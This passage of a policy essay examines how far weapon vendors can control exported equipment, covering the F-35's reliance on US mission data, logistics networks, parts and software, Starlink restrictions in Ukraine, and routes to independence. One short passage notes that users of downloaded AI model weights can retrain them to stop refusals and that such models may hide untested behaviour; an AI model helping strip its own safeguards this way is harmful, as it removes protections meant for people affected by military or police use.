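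Analysts who agree that the F-35 has no kill switch disagree about how much losing American support would hurt. Trevithick and Rogoway expected a fleet without that support to "quickly start to become unusable". The Aviationist expected the jets to remain flyable but become much harder to maintain and much less useful in combat. The accounts differ partly because a jet can be fit to fly but unfit to enter defended airspace, and partly because losing some kinds of support would affect it much sooner than losing others.

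The argument returned in October 2026, after Ukrainian forces reported new speed limits on their military satellite terminals. *The F-35's Software Dependencies* (Marinero, 2026) used the limits to argue that Washington has operational control of the jet without a literal kill switch. In November, *F-35 kullanacak müttefik ülkeler tedirgin* ("Allies due to fly the F-35 are uneasy"; Makas, 2026) described NATO countries worrying about an "emergency button". The speed limits are weak evidence about the F-35, because the jet can take off without a network, while a satellite terminal needs its operator's network constantly.

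### Mission data

An F-35 uses a mission data file, compiled for a particular region, to identify the radars and missiles its sensors detect. Mission planners also use the file to plot a route on which the enemy is least likely to see the aircraft. Without a good file, the pilot is more likely to fly into range of a missile battery.

Aronson's *Italians produce first F-35 MDF* explains that American policy requires the partner countries to develop these files inside the United States, which they do at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing's *F-35 Partner Support Complex* lists three laboratories there. In one, 40 British and 20 Australian military personnel work with 30 Americans. Another has eight Italians, seven Norwegians and 35 Americans. The third, with 40 Americans, serves all the other foreign users. The foreign governments pay the whole cost, but security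 rules reserve some of the work for US citizens. Britain, Australia and Canada now run their shared laboratory as a joint squadron, according to *Allies Strengthen F-35 Mission Data Partnership*, but it is still on an American base, and Washington could end their access by barring them from the base.

A jet keeps its last mission data file after a cut-off, so nothing changes on the first day. How quickly the file then goes out of date depends on the enemy. NAVAIR's *NAWCWD Team Delivers F-35 MDF in Record Time* (2024) gives three months as the usual time to produce one. When a Marine squadron on the carrier *Abraham Lincoln* had to leave for the Middle East early, the team finished a new file, with more than 100 intelligence updates and design features, in six weeks. It still reached the Marines two weeks after they arrived in the region, and they had presumably relied on an older file until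 then.

Other American aircraft now get such information much faster. Breaking Defense's *Rapid Raven* reports that the 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which used to send updates every quarter, can now send more than 30 Air Force systems updates on new threats within three hours. An air force without new files might notice the loss within days or weeks in a war against an enemy that keeps changing its radars, but only after months in peacetime.

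The user would also lose American help in interpreting its own jets' sensor recordings. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, engineers at the reprogramming centres in the United States study these recordings after a flight and decide whether the file needs changing. A country could try to do this work at home, but even with a lot of American training, Italy did not complete a file of its own until about five years after the first Italian arrived at Eglin in 2017.

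None of this would do much to restrain a government that bombed its own cities. Protesters and most rebels have no radar, so a mission data file from two years ago would be good enough against them.

### The logistics network

Squadrons manage the F-35 through ALIS, the Autonomic Logistics Information System, which Lockheed developed. They use it to plan missions, order parts, guide mechanics through repairs and keep each aircraft's maintenance record. The Pentagon is replacing it with a cloud-based system called ODIN, the Operational Data Integrated Network, but had not finished by early 2026. Only Israel has negotiated the right to operate its jets outside this network.

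A Lockheed executive told Defense News that the system linked each squadron's server to a national server, and the national servers to a single global one (*Could connectivity failure ground F-35?*, 2016). A squadron could work alone for about 30 days, storing its data until the connection came back.

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, warned that the failure of a central server "could take the entire F-35 fleet offline", because the system had no backup. Lieutenant General Christopher Bogdan, who ran the programme office, flatly denied that a lost connection could ground the fleet. His office argued that, at worst, squadrons would have to track maintenance by hand, as they did with older aircraft. General Ellen Pawlikowski compared ALIS to a laptop that works without the internet until its owner needs to send something.

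Bogdan's argument was the stronger one, at least about flying. In 2020 GAO reported that squadron leaders had sometimes flown a jet when ALIS signalled that they should not, accepting the extra risk to complete a mission. Commanders could overrule that warning, unlike the lock on the stolen harvesters. GAO's concern is more convincing for a longer cut-off. A mechanic can fit a spare part without ALIS, but Pawlikowski pointed out that somebody eventually has to record its use in the system, or the supply chain will not replace it. Within hours, a cut-off user would be unable to order parts, and after about a month its records would become a burden.

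Trevithick and Rogoway considered whether Washington could also ground a customer's jets by sending bad data through the network. They noted that this, if possible at all, would breach the contract and might endanger the rest of the fleet. The Aviationist stressed that neither ALIS nor ODIN connects to the controls that fly the aircraft. But mission data reaches the jet through the same system, and a corrupted file could in principle leave a pilot unaware of a particular missile. There is no sign that anyone has tried this.

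Some users worried more about what the network could reveal. For *Two F-35 partners threatened to quit the program*, Insinna (2019) obtained documents showing that at least two unnamed countries had threatened to leave the programme or stop sending data unless the Pentagon limited its access to their information, which could show when and where their jets flew. Lockheed then received $26 million to develop a filter. Such access is an example of the panopticon effect that Farrell and Newman described, and it would also let a supplier estimate how long a cut-off fleet could last.

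### New software

Winslow Wheeler, who worked on defence in the US Congress for three decades, told Dazio and Copp that delayed updates could make an entire fleet inoperable. He may be right about mission data in wartime, but the record for the jet's main software suggests that users can go a long time without an update.

The Pentagon's testers reported in 2026 that American F-35s had gained no new combat capability in the 2025 financial year. According to DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, the program office had planned to release a new version of the software in March 2023 but had still not done so by the end of September 2025, more than 45 months after the first test flight. American squadrons kept using older software. During the 2025 financial year, the testers filed 17 deficiency reports on the new version, many of them about functions that had worked before.

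A foreign air force that received no new versions would therefore fall behind over years. It would be in trouble sooner if someone found a serious security flaw, or if it needed the jet to carry a new weapon. It probably could not write the fix itself. The jet presumably accepts only signed software. The Dutch politician Gijs Tuinman implied this when he said, as quoted in *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, that "you can jailbreak an F-35 just like an iPhone".

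### Parts and repairs

F-35 users draw most of their spare parts from a shared global pool, so an air force cannot easily build up a large stock of its own. The pool often runs short. GAO's *F-35 Aircraft Sustainment* (2019) found that F-35s could not fly nearly 30% of the time between May and November 2018 because they lacked parts.

American jets have become less available since then, though nobody has cut them off. Between the 2021 and 2025 financial years, the share of time that a US F-35 could perform at least one of its missions fell from 67% to 44%, and the share of time that it could perform all of them fell from 38% to 25%, according to GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026). Missing parts and slow repairs were among the main causes, although the Air Force also blamed the fall in 2025 on corrosion and on new jets delivered with unfinished software. Lockheed told Defense News that it had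 invested more than $2 billion to speed up the supply of parts (*Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds*, 2026). The program office wants the jets ready for at least one mission 80% of the time by 2030, and estimates that this will cost $13.7 billion more than the services had planned to spend.

Many repairs also have to happen elsewhere, because manufacturers seal the boxes that hold the most sensitive electronics and users must send them back to designated depots. Repairing the stealth coating takes special equipment. Even American mechanics cannot repair some corrosion without a contractor, because Lockheed has kept much of the technical data. A country without access to the depots would have to start grounding jets once it ran out of working spare boxes, which would probably take months.

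Smuggling parts for the F-35 would be harder than it was for earlier aircraft. Trevithick and Rogoway thought it might be impossible to get them outside the official supply chain, because they are complex, made to very fine tolerances and tightly controlled.

### What Lockheed can withhold and what only Washington can

The American government controls the mission data laboratories and can refuse to approve exports. Without that approval, Lockheed cannot lawfully send a part or an engineer, even if it wants to keep the customer. In 2019 the United States blocked the delivery of F-35s that Turkey had already paid for.

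In 2012 the F-35 programme decided that the US government owns spare parts until someone installs them in an aircraft. A part from the shared pool stored in Norway would therefore be American property, though in a serious dispute Norway might well keep it.

Lockheed mainly controls knowledge. It writes the software, holds technical data that the Pentagon has tried for years to obtain, and employs engineers who can fix what squadrons cannot. Pratt & Whitney has a similar position with the engines. These companies also manage most of the parts. In 2023 GAO found that the main contractors, rather than the program office, kept the records of spares held at other companies' sites. *Pentagon can't track millions of F-35 spare parts, watchdog finds* (Peck, 2026) reported in November that the department still "struggles to account" for those spares.

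If Lockheed refused to support a foreign government that was using its F-35s against its own people, but Washington wanted the support to continue, Washington could keep supplying mission data and order the release of parts it owned. It might also use the Defense Production Act to compel the company. But it might not know which warehouse held the part a squadron needed, even if it owned that part. Lockheed's power to cause delay and expense for some time would therefore fall well short of a veto.

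The estimates in the table assume a user that loses everything at once and has no special arrangements.

| What the user loses | When the loss would probably matter | Who can withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| American satellite links | Minutes or hours, for missions that need them | Washington |
| Mission data updates | Days or weeks in a war with a capable enemy; months in peacetime | Washington |
| Connection to ALIS or ODIN | Hours for ordering parts; about a month for keeping records | Washington, and Lockheed in practice |
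| Parts from the shared pool | Weeks or months | Washington owns them; contractors can delay them |
| Depot repair | Months | Both |
| New software versions | Years, or sooner if a serious fault appears | Both |
| Export approval | At once in law; in practice, as fast as the parts and repairs it covers run out | Washington |

### An invented air force

A simple example with invented figures shows how these delays add up. An air force has 36 F-35s, each flying 15 hours a month, and a part the jet cannot fly without fails once every 60 flight hours. The fleet flies 540 hours a month, so it has nine such failures a month. If it holds 27 spares of the right kinds when the supply stops, it can replace every failed part for three months, and people outside the air force might not notice any change.

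After that, each failure grounds a jet. A jet that flies 15 hours a month has about a one-in-four chance of failing that month, so the air force loses about a quarter of its remaining jets every month. It has 36 jets at the start, 27 after one month, 20 after two and 15 after three. The monthly losses shrink because fewer jets are left to fail.

Mechanics would, however, take working parts from the grounded jets to repair others. A jet with a broken fuel pump, for example, still has a good radio that another jet can use. Suppose ten kinds of part cause all the failures, and each kind fails equally often. One grounded jet could then supply the other nine kinds, so ten failures would ground only one aircraft. The air force would lose 2.5% of its jets a month instead of 25%.

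Real failures are rarely so evenly spread. A Lockheed study in 2025 found that suppliers could not make enough of 48 parts, about 2% of the total. GAO had already identified one of them, the cockpit canopy, as a leading reason jets could not fly. If one kind of part causes half of all failures, stripping grounded jets helps much less, because each failure of that part takes the only good copy from another jet. The fleet then loses an eighth of its jets each month.

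| Months after the spares run out | No stripping | Stripping, with one part causing half the failures | Stripping, with failures spread evenly over ten parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| 1 | 27 | 32 | 35 |
| 2 | 20 | 28 | 34 |
| 3 | 15 | 24 | 33 |
| 6 | 6 | 16 | 31 |
| 12 | 1 | 7 | 27 |

The last column is too optimistic, since mechanics break some parts when they move them and other parts are not worth moving. But the comparison suggests that a few scarce parts matter more than the total number of failures. A supplier that wanted to weaken a fleet quickly would withhold those parts, and a user preparing for a cut-off would try to stockpile them.

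An air force can also change how much it flies. The 27 spares would last nine months if each jet flew five hours a month, but only about three weeks at 60 hours a month, a demanding wartime rate. An air force can therefore save its jets for the operation it cares about most, though its pilots would get less practice.

The example optimistically assumes that all 36 jets work at the start. At the American rate for 2025, only about 16 would be ready on an average day, even before anyone cut off the supply.

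### Iran's fighters and Britain's missiles

Iran kept some of its F-14 fighters flying for more than forty years after the 1979 revolution, without American support. The United States had delivered 79 of them to the Shah's government and stopped supporting them after the revolution. Iran flew F-14s throughout its war with Iraq from 1980 to 1988. Its mechanics stripped grounded jets for parts, made some parts themselves and obtained others on the black market. In 2007 the Pentagon stopped selling surplus parts from its own retired F-14s for fear that they would reach Iran.

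Iran's experience casts doubt on predictions of a quick collapse, but it applies only partly to the F-35. The F-14, designed around 1970, did not depend on mission data from Florida or on a global computer network. Iran also considered a jet useful if it could fly and find a target. A country that bought the F-35 to evade modern air defences would lose that ability long before its last aircraft became unflyable.

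The Trident Commission expected Britain's nuclear force to decline much faster without American support. Britain builds its own submarines and warheads but draws its Trident missiles from a stock it shares with the US Navy. The commission, an independent group led by two former defence secretaries and a former Liberal Democrat leader, examined between 2011 and 2014 whether to renew the system (BASIC's *The Trident Commission*). According to a press report preserved by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to news articles, the commission concluded that if the United States withdrew all cooperation, the British force would probably have "a life expectancy measured in months rather than years".

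That estimate was an untested judgement, and it rests on a high standard for survival. A nuclear deterrent has to be ready all the time, so Britain's would fail once it could no longer keep a submarine on patrol with missiles it trusts. Iran could lose half its F-14s and still have an air force. Even by the higher standard, the Commission's estimate was in months. A submarine already at sea with its missiles on board would not have to return the day Washington ended its cooperation.

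### A long war and a short coup

A decline over months can matter a great deal in a long war. An air force that expects to fight for a year has to assume that fewer of its jets will be able to fly and that its mission data will become outdated as the enemy adapts. A government that knows this may decide not to start the war, or may settle while it still has something to bargain with. A slow decline also gives the supplier time to correct a mistake by resuming deliveries before the user has lost much.

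Bronk thinks European allies worry too much about this. He argues that if the United States cut off their F-35s during a war, it would be trying to stop them from defending themselves, and they would have far greater problems because they also rely on American forces to destroy enemy air defences, run command networks and replace munitions. His argument is persuasive for a war with Russia but weaker for a quarrel with the United States itself. By mid-2025 Trump had repeatedly refused to rule out using force to take Greenland from Denmark, and Denmark's F-35s depend on the laboratory at Eglin that only Americans staff.

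A coup is over too quickly for the loss of vendor support to matter. If the hypothetical air force joined one and flew each of its 36 jets for six hours a day over three days, it would fly 648 hours and have about 11 grounding failures. It has 27 spares, but even with none it would finish with about 25 working jets. In July 2016, Turkish officers flew F-16s, another American design, over Ankara in a coup attempt that had failed by the next day. Stopping the supply of parts that night would have made no difference to either side.

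A cut-off could still affect what happens after a successful coup. The new rulers would want an air force for years, and they would have to find another supplier or persuade Washington to accept them.

The F-35 probably needs more support than almost any other exported weapon. If an F-35 fleet can keep flying without its vendor for longer than a coup lasts, then patrol drones and armoured cars can keep working too, because they have fewer parts and far more suppliers for those parts. A vendor could stop such equipment within days only if the equipment depended on the vendor's network, a hosted model or a short-term licence.

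## Whether users can free themselves from the vendor

A force that expects to lose its supplier can prepare by altering the equipment without permission, bargaining for independence before it buys, getting domestic law changed or replacing the product. The cheaper options generally leave it more dependent on the supplier.

### Altering the equipment without permission

In February 2026, Gijs Tuinman, then the Dutch state secretary for defence, compared the F-35 to an iPhone on a podcast and said its software could be jailbroken. Jailbreaking a phone means removing the manufacturer's restrictions so that it runs software the manufacturer has not approved. Tuinman offered this as a last resort for a country that still wanted upgrades after relations with Washington had broken down. He gave no details, and The Aviationist's *Dutch Defence Secretary Boldly Claims F-35 Software Could Be ‘Jailbroken’*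 (2026) noted that outsiders could not verify the claim. He left office later that month, when a new government took over.

David Cenciotti, the editor of The Aviationist, argued in *No, You Can’t Just ‘Jailbreak’ the F-35* (2026) that the jailbreaking comparison is misleading. To run its own software on the jet, a country would probably need the keys that sign the software, the systems used to build and test it, and a trusted way to load it onto the aircraft. Engineers might reverse-engineer the existing software, but knowing how it works would not be enough to change it safely. Cenciotti acknowledged that the jet's security design is secret and that he was reasoning from standard practice. He called independent modification extraordinarily difficult rather than impossible.

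Even a successful jailbreak would not supply spare parts. *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone* warned that tampering could provoke Washington to cut off supplies, which would soon ground the jets. That threat deters a country only while it is still receiving parts. Once Washington had stopped supplying them, the country would risk little more by breaking into the software, and it might be able to load its own threat data into jets that could still fly for months. But it would have to begin the work years earlier, in secret, while it still wanted American support.

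Users of cheap drones have had far more success in escaping vendor control. The Chinese manufacturer DJI builds height limits and no-fly zones into its consumer drones, and in April 2022 it suspended business in both Russia and Ukraine. Both armies kept buying the drones through middlemen. Russian developers distribute altered firmware (the device's basic software) that removes the limits and makes the pilot harder to locate. But its users now depend on those developers instead. In July 2025 intruders broke into the system that distributes one widely used version, and the developers told drone units to disconnect their update terminals.

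It is less clear how often Russian arms plants have defeated the locks on machine tools, the computer-controlled lathes and mills that cut metal parts. To keep a tool sold to a car factory from ending up in a missile factory, some Japanese and German manufacturers fit a sensor that detects when the machine has been moved and stops it until they approve the new location. Russian arms plants have continued to use foreign tools since 2022, but this does not show that anyone broke a lock. Many of those tools arrived before the war and never moved, and middlemen may have delivered others straight to the plants.

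Drones are easier to free from the vendor's control than fighters because an engineer who ruins a drone can try again on the next one, whereas a mistake in a fighter's software may kill the pilot. A drone also needs little from its manufacturer afterwards. These differences matter more than money. Suppose that removing the vendor's control costs $20 million in engineers' time for either product. Spread over 200,000 drones worth $2,000 each, this comes to $100 a drone, or 5% of the price. Spread over 40 jets worth $80 million each, it comes to $500,000 a jet, or less than 1% of the price.

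### Independence by contract

Israel is the only country known to have negotiated a large degree of independence for its F-35s. According to *F-35 Software Could Be Jailbreaked Like An iPhone*, it operates them outside the American logistics network and is allowed to install its own software and do depot repairs at home. These terms remove several of the delays that would weaken another country's fleet. Israel still needs foreign parts and American export approval, so a cut-off would hurt it too, but probably later.

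Other buyers have obtained much less. The Netherlands and some others have separated parts of their reprogramming work from the rest of the programme, but the work still takes place in the United States. In a 2019 interview that The Aviationist reprinted, the Italian commander Davide Marzinotto looked forward to software that would let Italy decide which logistics information left the country. That software would protect Italy's secrets but would not let it change the aircraft.

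A customer has the most bargaining power before it signs, when the seller still wants the order. Once an air force has bought the jets, trained its pilots and retired its old aircraft, it has little left to threaten the seller with. The Netherlands, for example, now flies no fighter other than the F-35.

When the Pentagon signed the original F-35 deal, it followed an approach called Total System Performance, under which the contractor kept responsibility for a weapon throughout its life. The Pentagon did not obtain the rights to the data it would need to maintain the jet. In 2023, Frank Kendall, then Air Force secretary, called this "acquisition malpractice" and said it created "a perpetual monopoly" (Losey 2025, *Allvin*).

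The Air Force says it has bought its next fighter, Boeing's F-47, on different terms. General David Allvin, then the service's chief of staff, told senators in May 2025 that the government had set the design framework and that "we own the mission systems". Other companies could therefore compete to upgrade the jet. Kendall had also promised a modular design that would let the Air Force replace one part of the system without going back to the original manufacturer for everything. The F-47 is still in development, so nobody has yet tested these terms in a dispute.

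Boeing's weaker position would not make a foreign buyer of the F-47 any freer, because the US government could legally stop exports and would hold more of the kind of technical knowledge that Lockheed keeps to itself on the F-35. When President Trump announced the aircraft in March 2025, he said that versions for allies would probably be toned down by about 10%, because those countries might not always be allies.

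### The American fight over repair rights

The F-35 contract reflected a wider policy. CSIS's *Who Controls the Wrench* explains that American acquisition rules encouraged the Pentagon to leave long-term support to contractors, and that manufacturers often ended up controlling the data needed for repairs. Roll Call's *Contractor curbs on repair data causing Marines 'significant' issues* (2026) reports that the Marine Corps' second-in-command wrote in July 2026 that contractors' limits on repair data were causing "significant" problems.

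Congress has tried twice to change this through the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence policy bill. The Senate's version for the 2026 financial year would have barred the Pentagon, with some exceptions, from signing contracts that did not give it access to what it needed for repairs. Contractors responded with a lobbying and public relations "blitz", according to Roll Call's *Defense contractors fight back against NDAA repair language* (2025). The final bill in December 2025 omitted the provision, although the White House, the Secretary of War and the secretaries of the Army and Navy all supported repair reform, according to the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren, Sheehy Blast Removal of Right to Repair from NDAA* (2025). Congress instead told the Pentagon to audit its contracts for missing data rights and determine whether bad laws or bad contracts had caused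 the problem (Fox News' *Trump-backed military right-to-repair plan stripped from Congress' final defense bill*).

The second attempt began in June 2026, when Representatives Maggie Goodlander, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, proposed giving the Pentagon "government purpose rights" by default. These rights allow the government to use a contractor's technical data and software for its own work and share them with other companies working for it, but not to exploit them commercially. A contractor that wanted tighter limits would have to show why it needed them. The House Armed Services Committee adopted the amendment by voice vote.

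The committee's chairman, Mike Rogers, warned that companies would have to choose between protecting their intellectual property and working for the Pentagon, and that many would choose to protect their intellectual property. His colleague Rob Wittman objected that nothing would stop the government from giving a company's designs to a third party. Harrigan answered that the amendment exempted commercial items and did not take anyone's patents or trade secrets (Breaking Defense's *HASC adopts FY27 defense policy bill, adds right to repair language* (2026)). Rogers's warning is most convincing for a software firm with many civilian customers. Lockheed could hardly stop working for the Pentagon, because no other customer could replace the Pentagon as a buyer of stealth fighters.

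The Senate committee approved a similar but narrower provision. Field (2026) points out in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* that it covers only non-commercial products and services and does not settle how the rights would apply to subcontractors. That gap could matter a good deal for a jet whose scarcest parts come from small suppliers. Both bills would also give the Pentagon more freedom to reverse-engineer parts, which means taking them apart to work out how to make more.

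The House passed its defence bill by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. According to POGO (2026), a group that monitors government waste, the Senate failed to bring its version to the floor, so negotiators had to work from the House bill and the Senate committee's text. On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, said the bill "has come together" and might pass as part of a year-end package (Rosenberg and Rainey, 2026, *Lawmakers Eye Year-End Megabill to Avert Shutdown, Fund Military*). The final text was not yet public, so the repair provisions could still be removed, as the previous year's had been at the same stage.

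If they survive, they will mostly help with new contracts. An army with the repair data could fix a truck or order a part from a second manufacturer, but it might still need the signing key to change signed software. The commercial exemptions would probably also keep the law from affecting the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, since the company sells its AI models to the public. The law would free only American forces, so an ally's F-35s would depend on Washington as much as before.

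### Replacing the product

A user can end its dependence on a supplier by finding or making a substitute. This is hard for satellite communications. Eutelsat, the French operator of the OneWeb network, said in April 2025 that it had fewer than a thousand terminals in Ukraine, where Starlink had roughly 50,000. The European Union signed a contract in December 2024 for its own network of about 290 satellites, IRIS², which it hoped to have in service around 2030. Sometimes a force can do without a satellite network. Both sides in Ukraine fly drones controlled through a trailing optical fibre, so the pilot needs neither a satellite nor a radio link. But the fibre limits the drone's range and cannot replace a network that connects a whole army.

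Making weapons at home takes even longer, and some foreign suppliers usually remain. Turkey decided in 2010 to develop its own fighter, later named Kaan, which first flew in February 2024. Turkey controlled the design, but the early aircraft use American engines, so it still needed US permission to build them in numbers. In September 2025 its foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, complained that the engine licences were stuck in the US Congress.

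AI models are much easier to replace, because some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how a model answers. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model on their own computers with no connection to the developer. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in November 2026. Moonshot can stop offering the download, but it cannot delete the copies other people have made.

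Users who download the weights can also weaken the limits the developer built in before release. Retraining the model on new examples often stops it from refusing certain requests. The licence may forbid some uses, but the developer could not enforce it inside a closed military network, just as Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy there.

A user who downloads a model still needs chips, electricity and engineers who can run a large model reliably. Governments can restrict the sale of chips, though this does little against a force that already has them. The downloaded model could also contain hidden behaviour that testers miss. It will fall behind newer models if the developer stops publishing weights, but an older model may be good enough to sort through informers' reports or match faces in a crowd.

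### The same freedom for an abusive ruler

None of these routes depends on why the user wants independence. The repair data that lets Marines fix a generator on a Pacific island would also help a president keep armoured vehicles running in American cities after the manufacturer withdrew its mechanics. Israel's terms protect its air force if a future American government changes its mind. They also leave Washington with less to withhold if it objects to how Israel uses the jets, as many critics of the bombing of Gaza have urged it to.

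The conflict is less severe for repairs than it first appears. Repair data is very useful to an army that has to keep its equipment working through a long war, but it would help officers planning a coup very little, because the coup would be over before they needed it.

Downloadable model weights would help officers attempting a coup much more than repair manuals would. A police force that directs its drones with a hosted model could keep operating after the vendor cut it off if it had a tested copy of another model on its own computers. Firmware that removes the daily licence requirement from a patrol drone would also let the force keep using it. A legislature could therefore give its army every repair manual, keep short licences on armed robots, and lose little of whatever protection those licences offer against a coup.

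Repair rights would matter more once a coup had succeeded. Repair data that a government owns passes to whoever takes power, much as Iran's revolutionaries inherited the Shah's F-14s and the mechanics trained to maintain them. The new rulers would then have less need to bargain with foreign suppliers.

Independence is also easier for large states than for small ones. China can build its own fighters, satellites and AI models, while a small state can build few of these, whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. Vendor control is therefore weakest over some of the governments that could do the most harm with an automated army. Suppliers can still use it to restrain a small dictatorship, but they could also use it to bully a small democracy.

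### Who can afford which route

The times below are rough estimates and assume that the user starts without preparation.

| Route | Who can afford it | How long it takes | What the user still needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered software on a cheap drone | Almost any armed force, and many insurgents | Minutes with ready-made software; months to write it | New drones and parts |
| Altered software on an advanced fighter | A rich state with an aircraft industry, if anyone | Years | Parts, engines and depot repairs |
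| Independence by contract | A customer the seller badly wants, before it signs | Years of negotiation and delivery | Parts and export approval |
| Repair laws | Mainly the manufacturer's own government | A year or more to pass; decades to cover old equipment | Suppliers able to make the parts |
| A home-built fighter | A large industrial state | 15 years or more | Often foreign engines or electronics |
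| A satellite network | A large state or a group of states | 5 to 10 years | Rockets and replacement satellites |
| A downloaded AI model | Any government with suitable chips, and many companies | Days to run it; months to build it into tested systems | Chips, electricity and newer models |

A medium-sized democracy such as the Netherlands could afford to keep a downloaded AI model ready, and it could bargain harder over its next fighter. It could pay for a satellite network only by sharing the cost with its neighbours, and it will probably have to depend on the United States for the F-35 for at least another decade. A police force in a poor country could manage little more than altered drones and a modest AI model, but these might still be enough to watch and intimidate a crowd.

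Officers planning a coup for next month would have no time to negotiate, legislate or build a fighter jet. But they could use drone software that someone else had already altered, or an AI model that their force had downloaded and tested before anyone knew about the plot.

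## Who gives the order: Starlink in Ukraine, 2022 to 2026

Ukraine has fought since 2022 without a real substitute for Starlink, the satellite internet service of the American company SpaceX. Its soldiers use Starlink to talk to their commanders, watch video from drones and aim artillery. Many of Ukraine's faster drones use Starshield, a more heavily encrypted service that SpaceX sells to governments and runs over the same satellites.

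Elon Musk runs SpaceX, the Pentagon is Starshield's biggest customer, and the Pentagon answers to the president. Musk, the Pentagon or the president might be able to decide what Ukrainian forces can do with Starlink. Restrictions affected the fighting four times between September 2022 and November 2026, and the orders do not all seem to have come from the same people.

### Kherson, September 2022

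In late September 2022, Ukrainian troops were advancing in the southern region of Kherson, which Russia had occupied that spring. Musk told a senior engineer in California to cut Starlink coverage there and in some other areas Russia had seized, according to a Reuters investigation carried by Insurance Journal. Three people familiar with the order said staff then turned off at least a hundred terminals, and the affected areas went dark on the company's internal map. One of them dated the cut to 30 September, and the others to around that time.

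Ukrainian drones watching Russian positions lost contact, and long-range artillery units struggled to hit their targets. Ukrainian troops were trying to surround a Russian position in Beryslav, a town east of the city of Kherson, but a Ukrainian military official told Reuters that the encirclement "stalled entirely". Ukraine later retook both Beryslav and Kherson, so the Starlink cut delayed the offensive but did not defeat it, although any Russian soldiers who escaped the encirclement could fight elsewhere.

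SpaceX called the report "inaccurate" but did not identify an error. Musk had written in March 2025, "We would never do such a thing." The evidence for the order comes from unnamed people, but two named witnesses who were in southern Ukraine confirm the outage. Taras Tymochko, a signals specialist stationed there, said it disrupted communications for several hours. Maryna Tsirkun, a drone expert, said it lasted several days for her and her colleagues. Neither could have known the cause, since users at the time suspected anything from a technical fault to sabotage.

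The evidence that Musk gave the order is fairly good, but the evidence that the order ruined the encirclement is weaker. It comes from one official and one military adviser on the side that failed, and other things may also have gone wrong at Beryslav.

The three people thought Musk feared that Ukraine's advance would provoke a Russian nuclear attack. On 21 September President Putin had called up reservists and threatened to use nuclear weapons. Musk was also spending weeks in private talks with senior American officials, some of whom shared his worry. He asked them whether they knew where and how Ukraine was using Starlink. None of Reuters' sources said an official had asked for the cut. When Ukrainians telephoned the Pentagon in a panic during the outage, they got few explanations.

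Of the four restrictions, this one comes closest to what supporters of an external veto hope for, since its apparent purpose was to prevent a catastrophe. But Musk seems to have known less than the governments involved, and was asking them for basic facts about how Ukraine used his network. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon when it lost Kherson, but this is only weak evidence that he was wrong, because an event with a one-in-twenty chance usually does not happen. The lack of warning is easier to criticise, because with a day's notice Ukrainian commanders could have postponed the encirclement or tried to change Musk's mind.

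### The refusal over Crimea

The Kherson order is easily confused with a decision about Crimea, which Russia had annexed in 2014. In his 2023 biography of Musk, Walter Isaacson wrote that Musk had ordered coverage disabled there in September 2022 to prevent an attack on Russian ships at Sevastopol. Musk replied that Crimea had never had coverage and that he had refused a Ukrainian request to provide it. Isaacson later conceded his account was flawed.

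If Musk's version is right, he refused to provide service in Crimea but did not cut it off. In that case, Senator Jack Reed's 2023 objection that no private citizen should have the last word on American national security applies more strongly to Kherson than to Crimea.

At the time, Ukraine had not bought most of the Starlink service it was using. SpaceX donated the first terminals, and Poland bought about 25,000 others and pays for their subscriptions. In mid-2023 the Pentagon signed its own agreement with SpaceX to pay for coverage in Ukraine. The research firm Quilty Space valued that agreement at $537 million, but the terms are not public. The agreement gave the American government, but not Ukraine, a customer's claim on SpaceX.

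### Early 2026: a restriction that Kyiv wanted

SpaceX has no licence to offer Starlink in Russia, but Russian forces obtained terminals anyway and mounted some on attack drones. A drone steered by satellite is hard to jam, and its pilot can follow a moving target from far away. In early 2026 Ukraine's government asked SpaceX to help stop Russian forces from using Starlink on drones.

SpaceX first imposed a speed limit that disconnected terminals in Ukraine moving faster than 75 km/h. The limit affected Ukrainian drones with ordinary terminals as well as Russian drones, and it left Russian terminals in trenches and command posts connected. SpaceX and the Ukrainian authorities then introduced a whitelist, which required Ukrainian users to register their terminals.

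Like the locking of the Melitopol harvesters, cutting off unregistered Starlink terminals disabled a product for people who were never meant to have it, but here it is clear who wanted it done. It also put some of the burden on lawful users. Volunteers and foreign donors had brought in many of Ukraine's terminals, so an unregistered one could belong to either army, and a Ukrainian unit that failed to register lost its connection along with the Russians.

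Ukraine reported retaking more than 300 square kilometres in the weeks that followed, a gain often attributed partly to Russia's loss of Starlink. This is plausible, because the timing fits and events at Beryslav suggest what happens to an army that loses the network mid-battle. But Russia was also slowing Telegram, a messaging app its soldiers relied on, at about the same time, and the two effects are hard to separate.

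The gain of 300 square kilometres was also modest, equal to an average advance of about 270 metres along a front of more than 1,100 kilometres. *The real cost of Ukraine's Starshield limits* (Cook, 2026) reports that Ukraine retook almost as much in the summer of 2026, at least 277 square kilometres around the eastern city of Lyman. The Russians had been without their terminals for months by then, so an advance of that size does not require a sudden cut-off. The whitelist probably helped Ukraine in the winter, but nobody has shown how much of the gain was due to it.

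### October 2026: the limit reaches Ukraine's own drones

On the night of 13 October 2026, Starshield terminals on fast-moving Ukrainian vehicles and drones began to lose their connections. An official in Kyiv told reporters that neither SpaceX nor the American government had given Ukraine's armed forces any notice. In the early accounts collected in *‘We lose Starlink and lose the interceptor’* (Stanciuc, 2026), terminals dropped out at speeds from 72 to 161 km/h, depending on the vehicle and the unit. A pilot in one Ukrainian corps repeatedly lost the link for 10 to 20 seconds while flying at 110 to 120 km/h. At 120 km/h a drone travels about 670 metres in 20 seconds, far enough to miss a lorry or hit a tree.

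Some units cancelled missions. One unit's medium-range strikes stopped, and the officer who commanded them exaggerated when he called the effect "comparable to a nuclear strike against us". By 15 October terminals worked at speeds of up to 160 km/h (about 100 mph), which was fast enough for vehicles and slow drones but not for interceptors, the fast drones that Ukrainian pilots crash into incoming Russian drones.

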